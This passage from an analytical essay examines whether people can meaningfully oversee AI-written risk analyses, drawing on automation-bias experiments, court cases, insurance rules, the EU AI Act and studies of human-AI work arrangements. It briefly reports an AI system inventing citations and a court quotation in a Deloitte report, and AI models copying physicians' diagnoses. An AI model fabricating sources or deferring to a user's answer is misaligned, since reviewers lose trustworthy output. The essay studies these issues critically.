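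Requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm by making a bad tool look acceptable. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. Courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences, judges are relying on it in the way that worried the court.

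The other harm is that blame moves down the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they weren't the ones who chose a tool with that record.

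Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public could then review the agency's justification. In nuclear licensing, someone would have to plant errors in the chapters and publish how many the expert reviewers caught, because saying that an expert reviews every chapter would not be enough.

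I think Green's argument is weaker for documents than for scores. A judge who sees "high risk" next to a defendant's name has almost nothing to check and will rarely find out whether the score was right, but a safety reviewer can compare a leakage limit with the design document. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So the evidence doesn't show that people cannot oversee AI-written analysis, though it is fair to say that the organisations relying on their oversight have rarely tested it.

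Even a capable reviewer needs the power to act on a doubt. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask whether the person in the loop has the time, information and incentives to contest what the machine produced. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends ensuring that people can use their right to override in practice. A rough test is to ask a firm when a reviewer last delayed a project and what happened to that reviewer afterwards.

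### Whether accountable people check more

The usual argument for holding people responsible is that it makes them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students using a flight simulator. Students made fewer omission and commission errors with the automated aid when they were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those who had to justify how quickly they responded, or how well they followed a moving target, did not improve in the same way.

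The effect of accountability depends on what people have to explain. An engineer who must explain every missed deadline but never an approved chapter is accountable for speed. Fixed deadlines of 12 or 18 months for reactor licences could put reviewers in the same position, unless someone also asks them to defend what they approved.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated routes that gave them chances to make both kinds of error, and told some that they would be held accountable. This made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already answer for mistakes in their job and so had little room to improve. But pilots who privately felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers discovered this afterwards,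 and the cause could run the other way, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

The pilots also tended to "remember" signs of trouble that had not been there but would have fitted their decision. This is a reason to be wary of explanations given after an accident. A reviewer may sincerely recall checking the wiring diagram without ever having opened it. Notes made during the review, or a log of which files the reviewer opened, would be better evidence.

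A newer experiment is closer to office work. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with help from an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. The opening screen showed only scores and keywords, so participants had to open an applicant's details to find these errors.

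One group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group (3.50 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't check more. Another group, who read that similar systems had made errors and that they should therefore check all the relevant information, did check more. Across the experiment, people who spent longer on the details and opened more pages chose better applicants.

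Both groups had been told to verify. The difference seems to be that one group was told about a legal duty and the other was given a reason to expect mistakes. A firm could easily give its reviewers such a reason by replacing "the reviewer is responsible for the accuracy of this document" with a list of errors from the tool's last ten drafts. But the students had nothing at stake and no named person to face, and an engineer who could lose a licence might react more strongly to responsibility.

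The listener's expertise may matter too. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* proposes that accountability works best when people expect to explain how they reached a judgement to someone competent to evaluate the answer. This is still a hypothesis, though it fits the flight simulator results well. If it is right, a plant manager who has to explain a decision to an experienced engineer holding the wiring diagram will prepare differently from one who has to fill in a form.

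Financial incentives are another way to hold people accountable for their work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's over-reliance on AI to the task's incentives, not just to individual failings. In its experiment, dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved results, while static ones led people to game the system for the reward. A flat bonus for each error found in a safety document could similarly encourage reviewers to submit many trivial corrections.

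None of these experiments tested people who had to answer for a long AI-written analysis months after approving it. A trial in the American Economic Association's registry, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), is testing how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects reliance on its forecasts, but it runs until December 2027.

### Directors who had not understood the accounts

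In some fields the law already requires decision makers to do more than sign. The clearest case concerns Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres. On 6 September 2007, its directors approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term, so investors would have thought Centro had more than a year to repay money that was due within 12 months. The accounts also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the end of the financial year.

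In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Australia's corporate regulator sued seven directors and a chief financial officer in the Federal Court. Justice Middleton described the directors as "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" and found no dishonesty, but ruled that they had broken the law. He wrote that directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others, but before approving them each director must read them, understand them and compare them with what he or she already knows about the company.

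This duty is limited. Middleton did not expect directors to be auditors or to have "infinite knowledge or ability". The directors knew about the debts, or should have, and needed only basic financial knowledge to see that the accounts misclassified them. When their lawyers argued that the duty would overburden directors, Middleton replied that the job was well paid and would continue to attract capable people.

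The judgment fits neither the authorship view nor the checking view very well. Middleton accepted that directors can understand accounts they didn't prepare, but not that they can rely on the company's processes instead of their own understanding. Centro's audit and risk committee, finance department and outside auditor all missed the misclassified debt. The directors could add their own knowledge of the business, much as a manager who remembers last year's rewiring could correct the figure for the leak detectors.

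Some directors now have AI summarise their board papers. An accurate summary of Centro's accounts could have repeated the mistake, because the accounts themselves had the debts on the wrong line. It might also have left out a note about repayment dates that could have jogged a director's memory. Australian law lets directors rely on information from employees, professional advisers and fellow directors if they do so in good faith and assess it for themselves, but a chatbot is none of these. It would be safer for directors to use a summary to decide which pages to read first, or to ask AI to list debts due within a year and then look for each one in the accounts.

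The penalties were mild, however. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), Middleton fined the chief executive A$30,000 and barred the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. The six non-executive directors received no punishment beyond the formal finding against them. According to Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Godfrey*, the Centro case established that directors need some financial literacy but not how much, and some may have hoped it was a one-off until another judge of the same court applied the principle in a later case.

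The duty covers financial statements, which directors must declare to be true and fair, but it does not automatically extend to a hazard analysis. A legislature could impose a similar duty on executives who accept a safety case. The Centro judgment suggests that this would be workable if the duty required only what an attentive person in that job could manage.

### Testing whether managers understand a model

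European insurance law goes further by letting supervisors test managers' understanding before anything goes wrong. Under the Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own model. To get approval, the insurer must pass the "use test" by showing that the model plays an important part in how it manages risk and makes decisions. An insurer that uses the model only to produce a number for the regulator fails the test.

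Those who run the insurer must also show an overall understanding of the model, including its structure, its limitations and how much it assumes that different risks offset each other. This last item, known as diversification, resembles the problem of the leak detectors. Suppose an insurer needs €100 million to cover storm losses and €100 million to cover a market crash. A common way to combine them is

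total = √(100² + 100² + 2 × c × 100 × 100)

where c is the correlation between the two kinds of loss. If they are unrelated, c is 0 and the insurer needs €141 million. If c is 0.5 it needs €173 million, and if the losses always rise and fall together it needs the full €200 million. A director who knows only that "the model gives €141 million" doesn't know that nearly €60 million of savings depends on storms and crashes having nothing to do with each other.

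Supervisors can examine this by interviewing directors without the modelling team in the room and asking which assumption matters most, what the model leaves out and what would happen if c were higher. They can also read board minutes for times when directors challenged a result or changed a plan because of it. These checks are close to the four tests of understanding, and a nuclear regulator could ask similar questions of the executive who submits an AI-written safety document.

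Directors can rehearse for an interview, and consultants will coach them. A board that wants its model approved also has a reason to collect examples of "using" it, whether or not it influenced any decisions. Unexpected questions about a case whose details have been changed are harder to prepare for, so they probably reveal more than asking directors to describe the model. But this questioning takes supervisors' time and makes little sense for a document that changes every week.

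### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, disregard or reverse the output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

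These obligations are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation published on 24 July and in effect three days later, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

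Article 14 also won't apply to much of the AI-written risk analysis discussed here. The Act excludes military uses, so it wouldn't cover a European version of the report on the Chinese ship. A tool that drafts safety documents for a chemical plant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, since the tool describes the plant's safety equipment but isn't part of it.

Where the article does apply, the evidence modestly supports it. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, a warning made people check more, but in Skitka's, a lesson about automation bias did not reduce omission errors. A warning on the screen may therefore help people catch a wrong leakage limit but not a missing power supply. Green's argument suggests that a supplier can satisfy the article merely by making oversight possible, and that the person responsible for oversight then takes the blame when it fails.

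### What a refund repairs

A client that buys analysis from a consultancy can try to protect itself by contract. In 2025 the Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system.

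Under the contract, the government recovered part of its money and the public got a corrected document. But a refund clause only helps when someone finds the errors, and in this case an outsider found them after officials had accepted and published the report.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, and that may well be true. If the recommendations didn't depend on the false references, the references had only made the report look better supported. If some finding did depend on them, somebody should have reconsidered it when they were deleted. An official who understood the argument could say which was the case. A refund doesn't provide that understanding, but a client could seek it before paying, for example by having the consultants explain the report in person.

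### Can liability and audit do the work?

Supporters of the checking view could answer that Centro's directors and Deloitte's clients had weak checks and little at stake. They could argue that if a company has to pay for the harm it causes and outsiders audit it, it will arrange good checks whether or not its executives can explain a correlation. Some evidence suggests that this kind of outside pressure changes behaviour. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British rule requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to their European peers, though the rule didn't require directors to understand climate science.

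Emissions are easier to measure than the quality of a risk analysis, though, and liability is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose careless review of AI drafts adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £500 million of damage. Careful review would remove that added risk and cost £200,000 a year. The expected damage is £500,000 a year, so the review is worth paying for. But if the company has only £50 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is £50,000 a year. A company that considers only its finances will skip the review, even if it fully understands the risk and the courts work perfectly.

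Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that has to cover the full £500 million will charge more when the review is careless. But the insurer then needs someone who can tell whether an analysis is careful or only looks careful.

Auditors also have trouble seeing what they are supposed to judge. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of the risks of AI. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledge none. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's disclosures, or lack of them, whether it manages these risks well, because that work happens inside the company. An auditor with a right of entry can see more, but a complete set of signatures and review dates shows only that people followed the procedure.

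Liability can also push people to defer to AI. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that psychiatrists may remain legally responsible but in practice defer to the system's output, partly because they worry about having to defend their decisions later. An engineer who wrongly overrules an AI system has to explain why, while one who accepts its answer can say that everybody else did the same. The review notes that there is little direct evidence of this from psychiatry, but the incentive is easy to recognise, and higher damages would strengthen it.

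The checking view is right that the plant manager doesn't have to understand everything. Liability and audit can lead the company to employ an engineer who does, and to give that engineer's objections some weight. But they work badly if each party assumes that someone else understands the analysis, with the manager relying on the reviewer, the reviewer on the auditor, and the auditor on the manager's signature. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the company to name one person who can explain the analysis and has the authority to stop the work, and then questioning that person about the power supply.

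## Whether a different division of work keeps people's understanding

Someone who has to answer a regulator's questions about the power supply needs to understand it, and reading an AI's draft is a poor way to learn. But serial review, in which the AI writes first and people check, is only one way to divide the work. An engineer could finish an analysis before seeing the AI's. Several people and an AI system could work separately and merge their results, or the AI could do only the clerical work. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares these four arrangements with a mathematical model. Serial review ranks last by a wide margin, but the ranking depends heavily on the model's inputs.

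### Siddique's model

Siddique, an independent researcher in safety engineering, argues that an AI draft leads its reviewer to think of fewer hazards, for four reasons. First, the draft steers the reviewer toward the kinds of hazard it already covers. If a draft about a care robot for old people covers mechanical failures and collisions, the reviewer will readily think of more of these but may never consider what a resident with dementia might do. Second, checking the draft takes attention away from looking for missing hazards, because only the checking has a clear end. Third, a reviewer who does think of another hazard may doubt it and drop it because the AI left it out. Fourth, managers who have seen the AI produce a draft in minutes allow less time for the whole job.

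For each of these, Siddique picks the share of the reviewer's ability that remains, then multiplies the shares together. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of a plant's hazards. The table tracks that engineer's chance of adding a hazard the AI missed.

| After the effect of | Share of ability left | Chance of adding the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 85% |
| Framing | 0.8 | 68% |
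| Attention | 0.3 | 20% |
| Self-doubt | 0.7 | 14% |
| Less time | 0.6 | 9% |

If the AI finds 65% of the hazards by itself, serial review finds those plus about 9% of the rest:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The engineer would have done better alone.

For the other arrangements, let h be the share of hazards that one person finds and a the share that the AI finds. When k analysts and an AI system work separately and someone merges their lists, the expected share is

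1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)^k (1 − a)

Here ρb is the share of hazards that all the analysts miss for the same reason. Siddique sets the overlap between analysts (ρ) at 0.3 and the chance of a shared blind spot (b) at 0.4, so they all miss the same 12% of hazards. With three analysts, the last term is less than 0.1%, and the result is 88%.

When the AI only formats documents, fills in templates and checks them against standards, the share is

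h × (1 − εδ)

There is a 3% chance (ε) that a task that looked clerical does affect the analysis, in which case it spoils half of the findings (δ). The result is 84%, slightly below what the engineer would find alone, with a 30% time saving on the clerical tasks.

In human-first work, the engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI for gaps:

h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × (1 − r) × a

The engineer accepts 70% of the hazards that the AI adds. The AI also loses some of its ability to find new hazards because it tends to follow the engineer's approach. Siddique sets this loss, r, at 0.3. The result is 90%, the best of the four.

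### Checking the ranking

Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The biggest drop comes from attention, because the model assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of the search time finds 30% of what a full search would. That is probably too low, since people tend to find the obvious hazards first. But doubling the figure to 60% raises serial review only to 71%. To match the engineer working alone, a reviewer would have to catch 57% of the hazards that the AI missed. The students in Skitka's flight simulator caught about 59% of the events that their aid failed to announce, but a gauge in front of them showed red.

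One of the printed results is wrong. Siddique's rule for safety teams is that serial review does no harm if the AI is good enough, and the paper puts this threshold at 74% of hazards. Siddique's own equation gives

0.85 × (1 − 0.1008) / (1 − 0.1008 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84

where 0.1008 is the product of the four numbers in the table. With an AI that finds 74%, serial review would find only 76%, nine points fewer than the engineer alone. A team that relied on the printed figure would approve an arrangement that made its analysis worse.

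The 88% for independent work has little to do with AI. If three analysts merge their lists without any AI, the same formula gives about 88%, and one analyst plus the AI gets about 84%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from having two more people. A fairer comparison would give serial review three reviewers as well, which would raise it to 73%, still far below 88%.

Evidence from medicine supports adding people. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined separate diagnoses of the same written cases and found that groups of just two physicians outperformed individuals. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that mixed groups of humans and AI were the most accurate of all, so adding AI may help further.

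The ranking also changes if the AI improves.

| Arrangement | AI finds 65% | AI finds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 85% |
| Serial review | 68% | 95% |
| Three analysts and AI, merged | 88% | 88% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | 84% | 84% |
| Human-first work | 90% | 92% |

Serial review overtakes human-first work once the AI finds about 91% of hazards. The 88% in the last column can't be right, because a merged list contains everything the AI found and so should cover at least 95%. The formula fails here because it keeps the share of hazards that everyone misses at 12%, even though the AI alone now misses only 5%.

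Siddique writes that time pressure applies to the engineer's first analysis in human-first work, but leaves it out of the calculation. If managers cut the time as severely as Siddique assumes for serial review, the engineer finds 51% instead of 85%, and human-first work ends up at 67%, no better than serial review. A milder cut, which reduces the engineer's ability to 0.85 of its normal level, brings human-first work down to 81%. A firm may therefore gain nothing from human-first work if it sets the deadline by how fast the AI can write.

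Nobody knows where current AI systems fall on this scale. To measure the share of a real plant's hazards that someone finds, researchers would need a complete list of them, and Siddique points out that no such list exists before the accidents happen. The best alternative is probably to use an old plant, where most of the hazards have already been discovered.

A count of hazards also doesn't show who could explain them. When the AI finds 95%, the reviewer adds less than half a percentage point. The resulting list is the best in the table, yet the engineer who signs it may understand less than one who worked alone and found 85%. Siddique recognises a version of this problem, noting that two hazard tables can look identical even though one came from careful human reasoning and the other from a lightly edited AI draft, and says assessors should therefore ask which arrangement produced each part.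 The answer would give a plant manager a useful hint about whom to call with a question.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experiments have tested parts of this, mostly on short tasks. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a "cognitive forcing function", a device that interrupts quick thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these devices to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "time-out" before a diagnosis.

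Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on people recruited online and analyzed the results from 199. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's advice, some waited 30 seconds for the advice, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

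| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced blind agreement by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on those questions than people who had never seen the AI. The functions did not change overall accuracy, so a firm that tracked only its average results would see no reason to keep them. The three designs did about equally well, so deciding first may have no advantage over a 30-second wait, at least for simple food choices.

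People found the forcing functions more complicated to use, and those who most liked working with a given design tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a firm lets its engineers vote on how to work with AI, they may well choose the arrangement that protects them least from the AI's mistakes.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded their answers before seeing the AI's, and 11 saw the AI's from the start. When the AI flagged a finding, those who answered first agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. The order hardly mattered for life-threatening findings, perhaps because everyone looked carefully at those. Answering first did not take noticeably longer.

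The two groups were about equally accurate, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, more than either group.

The radiologists who went first made strikingly little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Siddique's figure of 70% for accepting the AI's suggestions looks optimistic by comparison. If the figure were 5%, an engineer who went first would find 85% of hazards with the AI's help, the same as without it. The comparison is rough, because some of the AI's flags were wrong and the radiologists were right to ignore them.

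Doctors in another study changed their minds much more readily. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormone disorders, then read an AI system's output and diagnosed them again. They corrected 35 to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. Three other junior specialists saw the AI's output from the start. They were about as accurate, but their answers followed the AI's less closely than the first group's final answers did. With only eight doctors, individual differences could easily explain this gap. Still, people who have written down their own view can apparently either cling to it or abandon it, so a firm can't assume that its engineers will weigh the AI's answer sensibly just because they wrote their own first.

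### When the AI follows the person

Another problem with having people answer first is that the AI may defer to their answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference works, 82% when they answered first and then consulted a specially instructed version of GPT-4, and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, physicians did 8.9 percentage points better when the AI went first.

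One likely reason is that the AI copied the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of them 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answer did not always help. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same kind of influence in tests of eight newer and older models, where a physician's reasoning could improve the AI's advice or make it worse.

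This matters most when the engineer is wrong. Suppose an engineer treats the two leak detectors as independent and asks the AI what is missing. The AI may suggest a third detector or a better alarm and never question the 1 in 10,000 figure.

The remedy takes little effort. The AI can do its analysis in a separate session, using only the plant's drawings, and the engineer can open it after finishing their own. In Siddique's formula, this sets r to 0 and raises the result from 90% to 92%. The gain could be larger, judging by Everett and colleagues' figures, although a person and an AI may give the same diagnosis because both are right, not because one copied the other.

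### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested both when people had access to AI and how much time they had, on a task closer to risk analysis. The researchers asked 393 people to act as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's settlement offer over water it had polluted. Participants had seven documents of mixed reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. They could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or never. The researchers gave points for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources, and took points off for errors.

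| | AI at the start | AI throughout | AI at the end | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Factual statements judged correctly, 30 minutes | 54.6% | 59.4% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the AI from the start, and those who began alone and got it only at the end did worst of all. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal is well supported statistically, although the gaps between particular groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance. It agrees with Siddique's formula, which, once time pressure is included, implies that human-first work is good only if people have time to do the first part properly.

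People who worked alone for 20 minutes and then used the AI also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it. Eight of them first argued only against the company's offer, then added arguments for it.

The evidence on understanding is weaker. People who had the AI throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it, but the groups did about equally well at telling true statements about the documents from false ones. Neither test included questions about why a conclusion held.

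### Dividing the task instead of taking turns

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

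The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which repeats their earlier analysis for generative AI and updates automatically. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. *AutoAnalysis* is therefore also a long AI-produced analysis with light human review, though a second AI system from a different family produced mostly matching results.

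If only accuracy matters, the result favors giving the analysis to whichever does it better, the AI or the engineer. A plant that also needs someone who can explain the analysis may have to accept a slightly worse list of hazards to keep an engineer involved, or pay for both a full AI analysis and a full human one.

Splitting the task between people and AI may reduce the loss of understanding. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments with split tasks may have differed in other ways too, and they have no data on learning or the retention of skills. Still, the idea suits the leak detectors. An AI system could go through every drawing and maintenance contract and list what the two detectors share, which is tedious work that people do badly. The engineer would then decide which of those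 items could disable both detectors, and do the calculation. The AI would do more than in Siddique's clerical arrangement, because it would take over part of the search, but the engineer would still do the steps that a person has to follow to explain why the answer is 1 in 196.

Deciding how to divide the work is difficult because sorting can look clerical, as it did at the NRC, and still drop the power supply from the engineer's list.

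### Asking people what they understand

A firm can ask people questions about an analysis to find out whether they understand it, rather than guess from its working method. Good output doesn't show that they do. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers extended an existing program with GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant. One programmer's new code passed all 13 tests, but the programmer scored only 5 out of 13 on understanding the program.

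However, using AI does not necessarily lower understanding when people use it to understand something. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, developers who were trying to understand code, not write it, averaged 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz with AI help and 3.23 without. A manager who uses AI to study a safety case may likewise understand it just as well, but on this evidence would not understand it much better.

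Oral questioning is the most obvious test of understanding. Universities have returned to it because written work is no longer good evidence of what students know. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) identifies two recurring limits: examiners' hours grow with the number of students, and fairness depends on scripted questions. Examiners' hours hardly matter at a plant, because questioning the manager and the reviewing engineer for half an hour each takes far less time than the week needed to read 208 pages carefully. The main difficulty would be finding an examiner who knows the plant.

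AI can conduct oral exams cheaply. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) reports exams for classes of 36 and 37 students, at a cost of about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam. Most of the expense was in writing the questions and marking scheme, which a course can reuse. A plant can't reuse questions for long because staff will share them. If the same model writes the analysis and conducts the exam, the exam probably won't cover a power supply that the analysis missed.

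Asking people what would happen if an assumption changed is quicker and harder to rehearse for, but the choice of question matters a great deal. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who had worked with an AI agent did worse than the others at recalling names, recognising their code and stating what a part was for, but about as well on questions about how a change would affect the web page. The researchers suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents may learn how a program behaves but not how it works.

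The same could happen at the plant. If asked "What if one detector missed 1 leak in 50?", a manager can halve the denominator and answer 1 in 5,000 without knowing what independence means. "What if one contractor calibrated both detectors?" is a better test of understanding, because the manager has to see that multiplying the two miss rates may no longer be valid. This question has no exact answer, so the examiner has to judge the reasoning.

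### Planted errors

A firm can test reviewers as they work, without an interview, by planting errors in the analyses they review. The type of error determines what the test measures. Changing a digit in a leakage limit tests whether the reviewer looks things up. To test understanding, the firm would plant a bad argument, such as a paragraph that treats different manufacturers as proof that two detectors can't fail together. Oertel and colleagues allowed participants no outside help while they searched for errors. Without a similar rule, reviewers could have an AI model find the errors for them. But if reviewers are free to use AI in their normal work, that rule would make the test unlike the job.

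A few planted errors give only a rough measure of one reviewer's skill. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and preparing 20 believable errors is already a lot of work for an experienced engineer. Pooling results across reviewers can help a firm judge whether its process works, but it won't show which reviewers to trust. Somebody also has to keep a list of the errors and remove every one before the document goes out. Under a tight deadline, one could be missed and create a hazard.

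### A conference that makes authors explain themselves

The largest current trial of such a test is at the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference. For 2027, the organisers therefore require every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

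Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties in it. A human author must be visible and do the talking, but AI may help with the slides. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper purely because the talk is poor.

STOC thus treats the quality of a paper and its authors' understanding of it as separate questions, and can reject a paper solely because its authors don't understand it. A nuclear regulator could do the same with a licence application. STOC's rule may exclude true and important results, since a proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it. Regulators have a better reason for such a rule, because the applicant will run the reactor.

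The videos would take a considerable but bearable amount of time. At 25 minutes each, videos for the 1,665 submissions STOC lists would run for about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one of them watched each video. Authors would also need time to make them. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) reports spending half a week on a polished talk for an earlier edition, when the videos were for the public, but the new rules don't require polish.

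It is unclear whether anyone will watch the videos. Viewers of Huiberts's latest video on YouTube stayed for about four minutes on average. Reviewers have more reason than casual viewers to keep watching, but they also have more papers to read. The organisers expect the videos to be useful mainly when someone suspects that the authors don't understand their paper. Watching them only in those cases is a reasonable way to save time, but it depends on someone becoming suspicious.

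A recording also gives no one a chance to question the author. An author could have AI write a script, rehearse it and read it convincingly, while many nervous people who understand their work will sound less sure of it. The organisers call the rule an experiment. Videos were due on 16 November 2026 and decisions on the papers on 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rule works.

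In safety work, if the manager made a short recording before the decision, investigators could also use it to learn what the manager believed about the detectors at the time, without relying on anyone's memory.

### Keeping the test real

Any of these methods can turn into paperwork, much as the Nimrod safety case did.

| Method | Main cost | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first work | A full analysis by an engineer | The engineer writes a page of obvious hazards, then opens the AI's draft |
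| Oral questioning | A competent examiner and new questions | Managers learn the answers from a briefing note |
| Changed assumptions | Choosing a change that matters | The changes only require arithmetic |
| Planted errors | Preparing and removing them | Reviewers learn what the errors look like |
| Recorded explanation | The speaker's time and a viewer's | The speaker reads a script and nobody watches |

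Human-first work is probably the easiest arrangement to fake and the one that takes the most effort to do honestly. A timestamp can show that the engineer's file came first, but not that anyone thought hard about it. Human-first work also doesn't help the manager, who won't write an analysis under any of these arrangements. Questions about changed assumptions suit the manager best, since they take minutes and don't require the manager to have done the analysis.

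Deadlines put pressure on all of them. If the questioning happens the afternoon the document is due, an examiner who hears a bad answer will be tempted to explain the point about the power supply and move on. Holding the questioning two weeks earlier would take no more work and would leave time to send a technician to look at the wiring. A firm should also count how often the questions lead to a changed analysis or a postponed signature. If that never happens in two years, the firm can remove a known hazard from the next draft and see whether anyone who passed the test notices.

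## AI developers' risk reports and the use of models to assess themselves

A plant can test its reviewers with a known hazard. AI developers have a harder job because they are looking for faults that nobody may have seen before, and they sometimes use the model they are assessing to help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described several such cases. The fact that it disclosed them doesn't show that other developers rely on AI any less.

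### What a risk report contains

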